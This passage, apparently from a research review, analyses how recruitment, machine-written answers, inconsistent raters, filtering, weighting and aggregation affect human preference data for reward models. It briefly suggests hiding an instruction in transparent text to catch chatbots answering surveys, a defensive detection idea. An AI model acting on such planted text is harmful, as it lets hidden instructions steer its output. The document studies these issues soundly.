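| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Chance could not explain the difference between Mechanical Turk and every other source, though it could explain the difference between Prolific and the in-person group. A developer can therefore avoid much of this problem by choosing a platform other than Mechanical Turk. The figure for Mechanical Turk may not apply to workers with the Masters qualification, which GEAR and Anthropic required. Mechanical Turk is also becoming unavailable as an option, since it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

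Failing a test does not prove that a machine answered. A person at home might fail by looking up an answer and pasting it in, whereas research assistants supervised the in-person group. The tests could also miss a very good agent. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed the four it attempted, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who write their own answers with a chatbot's help.

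Chatbot help may be much more common than full automation, which would explain why other estimates vary so widely. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that Prolific paid for and that used Prolific's detection tool. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

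The typing record was the most effective of the five tests in these survey studies, but it can't be used in a preference study where participants only click on the better reply. A researcher could add a short written question, as Community Alignment did by asking people to explain their choices, or hide an instruction in transparent text. Without a test of this kind, a developer could train on a chatbot's preferences while believing they were people's.

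The comparisons also cover paid panels and students rather than unpaid volunteers. Volunteers earn nothing by handing the work to a machine, but OpenAssistant's organisers still had to ban people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, perhaps to climb leaderboards that rewarded quantity. Open links also let in people whom no platform has vetted. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey promoted through professional networks and social media in September 2025. Its organisers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week they received 2,334, most of which they suspected were machine-written.

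### Participants who contradict themselves

An honest, attentive person may still have no preference to report. Political scientists have known this since Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens when people judge language models, and that developers should check for it before considering how to combine people's labels.

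Researchers looked for contradictions in two sets of ratings. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a participant scored identical replies from the same model to the same message at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases involved no real preference, mostly because the exchange was too trivial. In another 14, they thought the participant had made up a judgement on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

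Some of these cases may not be changes over time, although the researchers describe them that way. Several of the messages, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", come from the middle of a conversation, and it seems unlikely that anyone typed them twice. PRISM showed two answers from the same model at each later turn, so these participants may have seen two identical answers side by side and moved the sliders apart because the task seemed to require them to prefer one.

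It is also hard to tell how common such contradictions are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) had inconsistent scores. The model's reply was the same in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and PRISM participants were asked to give different scores to different replies. In an appendix check with the same similarity threshold, they find 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. This larger pool may consist mostly of pairs of answers to the same message, since PRISM's 8,011 opening messages, with up to four answers each, would produce at most 48,066 such pairs.

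In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 participants rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That person was probably reacting to the wording. But participants as a group rated the second request 15 points lower, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

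### Removing inconsistent participants

The most quoted result of Ghafouri and colleagues uses a different measure, which involves no repeated questions. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each participant and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

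A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers treat a high ratio as a sign that the person has no stable view.

Widely varying ratings within a topic can also be a sign of careful judgement. Suppose that three of five privacy requests are about protecting one's own address and two are about finding somebody else's. One participant disapproves of the whole subject and rates them 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80. Another rates the protective ones 10, 15 and 10 and the intrusive ones 90 and 95. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratio of the variance within the topic to that figure is about 0.02 for the first participant and 2 for the second. By this measure the second participant is about a hundred times less consistent, even though they might give exactly the same ratings a week later.

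Participants with below-median inconsistency rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent people are systematically more permissive. The example suggests that the difference could instead arise because people who condemn whole subjects give high harm ratings and get low inconsistency ratios.

To test whether this affects training data, the researchers repeatedly drew five participants at random and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful (a rating above 50). They report that removing the inconsistent participants changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when all five participants came from the more consistent half and 11 when all five came from the less consistent half, but it doesn't give the total number of requests. If 18.6% refers to the 17 changes, there were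 about 91 requests. If it refers to all 28, there were about 150, and removing the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

Some of those changes may be due to chance, because dropping any half of the participants would probably change the result of some close votes. The paper gives no figure for dropping a random half. It shows that the choice of filter can change which requests a safety dataset marks as harmful, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. The researchers say the effect on reward models still needs to be tested.

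Recruitment seems to have little effect on this kind of inconsistency. Age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences between participants' ratios. The variance in ratios between themes was over four times the variance between people (0.036 against 0.008). This fits the idea that unstable judgements come mostly from the question, although some themes may contain more varied requests than others.

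### Participants who don't notice a swap

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if someone altered their choices. Fifty Prolific members each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants the reply they had picked on a new page and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that identified it as the participant's selection.

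Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and many defended a reply they had just rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. This extends a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice that a researcher had then switched them.

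The 91% figure does not estimate how many preference labels are meaningless. Wu swapped the replies after participants had chosen, so the original labels were unaffected, and nobody had to choose again. In 69 of the 200 cases, the written reason fitted the reply the participant had originally picked, which suggests that the person remembered it and perhaps didn't look closely at the new page. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply was the wrong one, so the count may have missed people who noticed the swap but assumed the website had made a mistake. The page also showed one reply at a time, whereas labelling software often shows both together.

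Showing participants the same pairs again a week later would have been a better test of whether the labels were stable. The study's closest measure is how often participants chose the same reply as Anthropic's original crowdworkers, which was 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This could mean that many of the choices were close to arbitrary, or that the two groups wanted different things from a reply.

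### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu also reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the same dataset at random and trained reward models on them. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved at 16.3% reversed labels for a small model and at 32.6% for a larger one. But the small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu warns that a developer who watches only accuracy would miss the damage.

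The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this pattern. If 90% of people prefer reply B to reply A, the gap between the fitted scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, the share for B becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The gap shrinks by more than half, to about 1.05, but B still has the higher score. With enough labels, random reversals don't change the order of the replies as long as fewer than 50% of the labels are reversed, so a halved gap doesn't mean the reward model is half as good.

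Random reversals still do some harm, because other errors can more easily obscure a smaller gap. Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 messages and let each reward model choose the best. The improvement over a random reply shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared at 50%. However, Wu measured that improvement with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows how far the choices drifted from that model's, not whether people would have liked them less.

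Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward model learned almost nothing useful, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Wu connects this to choice blindness, arguing that people are most easily misled about close decisions. The evidence for that claim comes from a separate experiment on language models, not from the 50 participants. Even if it is true of people, they would presumably label some close pairs correctly, whereas this test reversed all of them.

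### What filtering removes

Developers usually want to remove participants who give unreliable labels. One way is to drop those who often disagree with everyone else, but people disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the disagreements in preference datasets into four classes: unclear tasks, differences over the style of a reply, differences over whether the model should have refused, and errors, which are the only class clearly worth removing.

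Suppose ten people judge 100 pairs of replies. In 60 pairs, one reply is plainly better. In the other 40, both are sound, but one is blunt and the other gentle. Eight participants read carefully, and of these, six prefer blunt replies and two prefer gentle ones. The other two participants click at random.

The majority always picks the better reply on the clear pairs and the blunt reply on the rest. The six raters who prefer blunt replies agree with the majority 100% of the time, the two who prefer gentle replies 60%, and the two who click at random about 50%. If the researchers require 75% agreement, they exclude the two who prefer gentle replies along with the two random clickers.

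| Participants kept | Clear pairs: share of labels for the better reply | Other pairs: share of labels for the blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 90% | 70% |
| The eight who read carefully | 100% | 75% |
| The six who pass the agreement threshold | 100% | 100% |

Among careful readers, 75% prefer blunt replies. The unfiltered labels put this share at 70%, while the filtered labels put it at 100%. The filter makes the labels more accurate on the clear pairs and less accurate on the pairs that are matters of taste. A lower threshold of 55% would keep the two readers who like gentle replies, but each random clicker would then have about an 18% chance of passing. If half of the pairs were matters of taste instead of 40%, the minority would agree with the majority verdict exactly as often as random clickers do, and no threshold could separate the two groups.

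Questions with known answers avoid this problem if the answers are beyond dispute. If participants must get at least nine of ten such questions right, all eight careful readers should pass, while someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance, far lower than with GEAR's four control questions. But if researchers take their "known" answers from pairs like the blunt and gentle ones, they are again testing for agreement, this time with their own preferences. Ordinary attention checks have limits too. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* warns that badly balanced trick questions can exclude genuine participants, and *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* notes that overuse has made the checks less effective.

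Researchers can check reliability by repeating some questions and comparing each participant's two answers. Someone who prefers gentle replies will choose them both times, whereas someone clicking at random will match their earlier choice only about half the time. Researchers should swap the positions of the replies the second time, because a participant who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Repetition also exposes participants who have no settled preference but can still pass easy questions with known answers.

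| Check | Careless clicking | Misunderstanding | No settled preference | Machine answers | Sincere minority views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Usually detects it | Detects it if the question depends on the point misunderstood | Misses it | Usually misses them | Keeps them if the answers are beyond dispute |
| Repeated questions | Detects it | Misses it if the person makes the same mistake twice | Detects it | Misses them if the machine is consistent | Keeps them |
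| Agreement with others | Detects it | Detects it unless many people share it | Detects some of it | Misses them if the machine picks popular answers | Often removes them |

None of these checks reliably detects a machine, so paid studies need separate tests for that. These tests can also remove sincere opinions. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk workers found it much more acceptable than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed everyone who failed a test. They present this as a case of machine answers distorting a result. However, some of the people they removed may have used a chatbot and truthfully answered that they saw nothing wrong with it.

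Whether filtering participants by agreement is legitimate depends on which of Coyne's roles they have. Such filtering suited OpenAI's contractors but would defeat the purpose of HUMAINE or PRISM. When a study's purpose is mixed, a method like Crowd-PrefRL could help distinguish participants who like gentle replies, and who agree with each other, from those who weren't reading.

Repeated questions can be used for more purposes, but they require many labels from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the questions, with at least 20 other questions before each repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which means 300 to 400 questions each at a 5% rate. Anthropic could have checked each of its regular crowdworkers this way, but most participants in PRISM and HUMAINE gave far too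 few labels. A project that recruits thousands of people for a few minutes each can repeat a question for some of them to estimate how consistent the whole group is. It can't identify which individuals had no settled preference.

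## How the make-up of a sample changes the reward model

A reward model can favour the wrong answer even if every participant reads carefully and reports a settled preference. Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of urban and rural users, and one of them asks for help declining a wedding invitation. Reply A makes a joke, while reply B is short and formal. Reply A is preferred by 80% of urban users and 30% of rural users, so 55% of all users prefer it. The table shows what a reward model would learn from three mixes of participants, assuming the participants from each group are typical of that group.

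| Source of the labels | Share preferring the joke | Joke's score minus formal reply's score |
|---|---|---|
| All users (50% urban) | 55% | 0.20 |
| A sample that is 80% urban | 70% | 0.85 |
| A sample that is 20% urban | 40% | −0.41 |

The last column gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the score difference at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the share *p* in the middle column. The joke still ranks first with the mostly urban sample, but the gap in scores is about four times too large. The mostly rural sample reverses the ranking.

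The error in the result equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the error in their shares. In the mostly urban sample, the groups differ by 50 percentage points and the urban share is 30 points too high, so the result is off by 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 points. If the groups had differed by only 4 points, the same sample would have been off by 1.2 points. A different mix can reverse the ranking only if the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. If 60% of rural users had liked the joke, it would have ranked first in every possible mix.

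A reversal in the majority preference matters because a trained assistant tends to give everyone the same answer. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people and 25 language models for advice on everyday dilemmas. Even when people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 91% of the time on average. The researchers did not investigate why, but with a system that behaves like this, a small change in the labels, from 51% to 49%, could change the reply for nearly every user.

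### Reweighting the labels

If the developers know which participants are urban and which are rural, they can correct the mix afterwards by post-stratification. Suppose the mostly urban sample supplied 1,000 labels. The 800 urban labels include 640 for the joke, and the 200 rural labels include 60. Each group should count for half, so the developers give every urban label a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every rural label a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The joke's total becomes 640 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5 = 550 out of 1,000, which restores the correct 55%. To train a reward model with these weights, they multiply the penalty for each label by its weight.

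The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on only 200 labels. Survey researchers usually estimate this loss with a formula from Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

The 1,000 weighted labels are therefore about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly as the mix becomes more uneven. If 89% of a project's labels came from men, as the survey of OpenAssistant's volunteers would suggest, weighting men and women equally would make 1,000 labels about as informative as 390. Weighting cannot correct for a group that supplied no labels.

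Post-stratification also assumes that the people who took part resemble the others in their group. Suppose the rural participants came from an online panel and their tastes are closer to those of city dwellers. If 60% of them like the joke, instead of the 30% typical of rural users, the weighted result is 70%. That is better than the unweighted 76%, but still 15 points too high. Weighting can also make a result worse. If only 60% of the urban participants liked the joke and the rural ones were typical, the unweighted share would be 54%, close to the true 55% by luck. The weighted share would be 45%, which reverses the ranking.

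The effective size is 640 in all of these cases, so it does not reveal bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of statistical methods, notes that Kish's formula measures the extra random variation from unequal weights but not any bias that remains. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) describes how such bias affected a poll for the 2024 American presidential election, even though its sample was matched to a target population.

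### Why a million volunteers may be worth 400 people

Collecting more labels from the same sort of volunteers does not remove this bias. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in a sample's average:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

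Here *f* is the fraction of the population that took part, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people differ. *ρ* is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer. It is zero if people who like the joke are as likely to take part as people who don't. Random selection keeps *ρ* very close to zero, but an open call doesn't ensure this.

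Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users and one million of them vote, so *f* is 0.01 and the square root is about 9.95. With 55% of users preferring the joke, *σ* is about 0.50. If *ρ* is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.50, or about 2.5 percentage points, so 57.5% of the voters prefer the joke. The correlation seems negligible, and so does the difference in voting rates that produces it: 1.045% of the users who prefer the joke vote, compared with 0.945% of those who prefer the formal reply.

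Meng then asks how many people, chosen at random and all answering, would give an equally accurate result. The answer is approximately:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{99} \times 40{,}000 \approx 404$$

The million votes are therefore about as accurate as 400 random ones. Treating them as a random sample would give a margin of error of about 0.1 points, when the true error is 25 times larger. If two million people voted, and the two kinds of user kept voting at the same relative rates, the share would stay at the incorrect 57.5%, while the reported margin of error would shrink further. For the same reason, Chatbot Arena could not make up for an unusual set of visitors by collecting millions more votes from similar people.

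Meng compared a large survey with the result of the 2016 American presidential election. The survey had understated support for Donald Trump by an amount that implied a correlation of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Calculating the correlation required the election result. Everyone in a sample took part, so the sample alone can't show how taking part relates to people's answers. Preference studies have no equivalent of an election result, but researchers could put some of the same questions to a small, carefully chosen sample and compare the results. Meng advises giving a small, high-quality sample far more weight than its size suggests when combining it with a large one.

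The result applies only to the average answer to one question, and *ρ* can be different for the next. It also assumes that the recorded answers are true, so it leaves out careless and machine-made labels. *Big data, big problems* (2021) raises a similar objection in reply to critics who had used Meng's formula to question two huge surveys on COVID-19 vaccination. The paper adds that no single number can measure how good a survey is for every purpose, and that a biased survey may still track changes over time. It also warns that a higher *ρ* need not mean that the selection of participants has got worse. In the chatbot vote, for example, going from one million to two million voters raises *ρ* from 0.005 to about 0.007, although the relative voting rates and the error stay the same.

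The million votes are only about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, but this matters less when developers need only a ranking. The votes correctly put the joke first, and an error of 2.5 points would reverse only nearly even comparisons. The 15-point error in the sample that was 80% urban is much more serious. It is about as large as the typical error in a random sample of 11 people, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not reduce it.

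### Many labels from one person

Developers also learn less about their users from a thousand labels by one person than from a thousand labels by different people. Suppose they want to know how much users like jokes, and ask for 1,000 comparisons between joking and formal replies to various requests. If one person who strongly dislikes jokes makes all the comparisons, the developers learn about that person in great detail and almost nothing about anyone else.

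Most people are less rigid than that. Let *c* measure how much more alike two labels from the same person are than two from different people, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (always the same). If everyone gives *m* labels, the effective number out of *n* is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

With *c* at 0.1, 1,000 labels from 10 people who give 100 each are worth about 92 labels from different people. More labels from the same ten would add little, because one person's labels can never be worth more than 1/*c* (here 10) labels from different people. If *c* were also 0.1 for Anthropic's crowdworkers, the labels from the 20 or so who supplied about 6,500 comparisons each would together be worth about 200 labels from different people.

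This calculation applies only to general leanings, such as a taste for jokes or long answers. A reward model still learns a great deal from the extra comparisons about other things, such as which replies are clear and which ignore the question, because each comparison involves new text. The value of *c* also depends on the task. In GEAR's floor plan, the right answer depended on the picture rather than the person, so *c* should have been close to zero, and one acquaintance's 327 labels could have been nearly as useful as labels from 327 people. However, this person might have had a habit, such as overlooking walls, that nobody else's labels would correct.

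Researchers can limit the influence of prolific participants by capping the number of labels per person or by giving each of their labels less weight. They also need to account for labels that come from the same person when they analyse their results. Otherwise they will treat 100 labels from one older participant as 100 independent pieces of evidence about older people.

### What one reward model learns from people who differ

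Even when a sample is perfectly representative, a single reward model has to combine preferences that conflict. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied labels affected by "hidden context", which is anything that influences a label but that the reward model never receives as input, such as who the participant was. They proved that a reward model trained on such labels with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give any answer any score.

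With only two replies, the Borda count follows the majority, but a third reply can change the result. Suppose reply C is formal like B but long-winded. The 55% of users who like the joke rank the replies A, B, C, because they prefer the shorter of the two formal replies. The other 45% rank them B, C, A, because they prefer even a long-winded formal reply to a joke.

| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
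|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (joke) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (short, formal) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (long, formal) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The joke (A) beats each of the other replies in a direct comparison, but the reward model ranks B first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares puts B's score about 0.53 above A's, for a predicted 63% of people preferring B to A, when only 45% do. The participants perfectly match the population in this example, so better recruitment wouldn't change the outcome. The developers could change it by leaving C out, so their choice of replies to compare can matter as much as their choice of people.

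Many people would call this outcome a sensible compromise, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while the joke is the last choice of 45% of users. The Borda count is easier to criticise when some people have far more at stake than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application assistant whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. These wealthy customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point less useful to each of 80 wealthy students and 10 points more useful to each of 20 poorer students. The average student gains 1.2 points, yet the wealthy students, who prefer the answer without the grant, provide 80% of the labels.

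Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average usefulness from comparisons alone, because comparisons leave out how much each answer matters to people. The Borda count gives the same ranking as average usefulness if people's differences follow the same pattern for every answer, but an answer about the Pell Grant breaks that condition because it matters enormously to a few students.

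People can also manipulate a Borda count. If everyone who likes the joke falsely claims to prefer the long-winded reply to the short one, the short reply's average falls from 72.5% to 45%, the long-winded reply's rises to 50%, and the joke wins with 55%. This seems unlikely with paid contractors, who gain nothing from it, but more likely on a public site where voters want a particular result.

The comparison with voting is only approximate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can write an endless variety of answers and changes during training. The theorem is better evidence of how a reward model handles disagreement than of exactly which reply a finished assistant will give.

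### Modelling groups or individuals

Developers can avoid some of this averaging by fitting a separate reward model to each group. In the wedding example, the urban model scores the joke 1.39 above the formal reply, and the rural model scores it 0.85 below. If the chatbot sends the joke to urban users and the formal reply to rural ones, it satisfies 75% of users instead of 55%. An unbalanced sample does less harm here, because the number of urban participants no longer affects the rural ranking. The study still needs enough rural participants, and they must be typical of rural users.

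This approach requires the chatbot to identify rural users, and it still disappoints the 30% of them who would have liked the joke. Fitting a reward model for each individual, as Dennler and colleagues did for their household robot, avoids this but requires labels from every user.

When everyone has to receive the same answer, separate models at least let developers see the conflict and choose how to settle it. In jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, a model predicts how individual participants would judge an item, and the developers decide whose predicted judgments count and in what proportions. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

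Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy doesn't require a record of who gave each label. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range is a sign of disagreement. It would give a wide range to the joke, which users rank either first or last. The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared answers by their average scores, but only 13% of the time when they compared the low ends of the ranges. The improvement therefore came from scoring disputed answers cautiously. The new model's accuracy at predicting which harmless answers people found helpful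 was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The disagreement in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test is indirect evidence of how the method would handle disagreement between groups of people.

### How much groups differ in their labels

The example assumes a large gap of 50 points between urban and rural users. How much recruitment matters in practice depends on how large such differences are. HUMAINE found that the ranking of language models varied with participants' age, but it did not compare age groups on identical conversations. Other studies have asked people from different groups to judge the same material.

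In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 Prolific members. The sample matched the American population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. Black participants' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White participants', and ratings from people aged 60 to 64 were about 0.31 points higher than those from people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings hardly differed. In another task, participants with a college degree rated the politeness of emails about 0.15 points lower than those who had only finished high school.

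These differences are modest on a five-point scale, and some are less certain than they appear. Each person rated about 50 comments, but the analysis allowed only for differences between comments, not for the habits of individual raters. If *c* is 0.1 after allowing for the comment, the true margins of error are about 2.4 times the published ones. With margins that wide, the difference between the oldest and youngest raters would probably still be statistically significant, but the difference between Black participants and Asian participants, the study's reference group, would not.

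Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the original scores for the same comments. White participants' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original raters were probably White. A simpler explanation is that an average of fewer ratings is noisier. If the sample had the same racial mix as the country, each comment received about six ratings from White participants but only about one from a Black participant. Given how little participants agreed with one another, that difference alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even if every group had the same taste.

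Taubenfeld and colleagues found less variation between groups. Their 550 raters, nearly all from the United States and Britain, made about 23,000 choices between two courses of action. In one dilemma, a manager who is as scared of layoffs as the rest of the team asks whether to admit it. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Men and women both chose the assertive action 49% of the time, and so did English and American raters. The biggest gap among the larger groups was in empathy. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

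However, averages across many dilemmas can hide large differences. Suppose urban users prefer the joke 80% of the time when declining a wedding invitation and 30% of the time when apologising to a neighbour, while rural users prefer it 30% and 80% of the time. Both groups choose the joke 55% of the time overall but differ by 50 points on each request. A reward model scores answers to particular requests, so it would matter a great deal who had labelled each one. The study is good evidence that no group was much more assertive or empathetic overall, but weaker evidence that the groups would give the same advice to the frightened manager.

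### Separating the participants from the base model

Differences in people's labels need not produce equally large differences in the reward model trained on them. A reward model usually starts from a language model trained on a large amount of text, and that text may partly determine how the reward model scores responses. To measure the effect of the participants, researchers have to use the same base model each time and change only whose labels they use.

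For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to questions related to gender. After the analysis accounted for individual rating habits, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, in which case an 18% reduction would turn a 50% chance into about 45%.

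The researchers then trained separate language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They trained directly on the ratings, with no separate reward model, and repeated the process with seven base models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'.

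This is the most direct evidence that the make-up of a sample can change a trained system. The effects are small compared with the wedding example. If two groups' feedback produces models that differ by 5 points, and the effect is proportional to each group's share, a sample split 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50 would move the result by about 1.5 points. Other decisions, such as how to combine ratings, had larger effects. Toxicity fell by 24 points when the researchers trained on every rating, but by only 16 when they used the majority rating for each answer. Using the majority rating also shrank the dataset to one rating per answer, but that can't fully explain the gap, because averaging the ratings shrank it equally and lowered toxicity by 23 points.

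There are two reasons for caution about the group effects. First, the results were similar across all seven base models, which suggests that they don't depend on the base model, but every model was trained on the same people's ratings. A different set of liberals and conservatives might have produced another result. Second, GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its standard for emotional awareness may differ from the participants'. Conservatives had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so they may have been satisfied with a plainer style. A lower score from GPT-4o-mini therefore doesn't show that conservative users would find the model trained on their ratings less understanding. Ali and colleagues could have tested this by asking people from both groups to compare the two models.

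People within each group also often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing someone's politics or race would therefore help a developer only a little in predicting that person's rating.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) studied seven publicly available trained reward models, three of them from OpenAssistant. Each model scored the possible answers to opinion questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers that different groups of people had given in American surveys and in PRISM. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' fit with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The fit depended more on the model than on the group it was compared with.

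The models were much more consistent in which groups they matched better or worse. On the American surveys, the correlation between two models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67, and the models best matched Southerners with less formal education. This would be strange if the participants' own opinions had shaped the models, since OpenAssistant grew out of a community of programmers.

The method may have produced part of this pattern. A reward model that gives similar scores to every answer will appear to have evenly divided opinions, so it will look more like a group whose members disagree than one with strong shared views. Consistent with this, the models tended to fit people with more extreme political ideologies relatively poorly. Overlap in the base models' training text is another possible cause. The seven models differed in base model, participants and training at once, so Elle's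 comparison can't separate these influences. It does show that the opinions a public reward model reflects may not match those of the people who labelled its data. Elle also added instructions to make the models reflect a chosen group, but this was not enough to overcome their biases.

Earlier studies leave the same gap. InstructGPT's test on held-out contractors compared people from one screened team, and PRISM's sampling experiment chose among finished models instead of training new ones. A fuller experiment would train reward models on labels from several groups, starting from several base models, and repeat this with new participants from each group. Real people from every group would then judge the results.

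### Tasks for which the mix should matter little

The mix of participants should matter least when everyone can see the answer, as in HuGE's kitchen; when participants apply someone else's clear rules, as in Uni-RLHF's driving task; or when one reply answers the question and the other ignores it. Different groups then make almost the same choices, so even a very lopsided sample does little harm.

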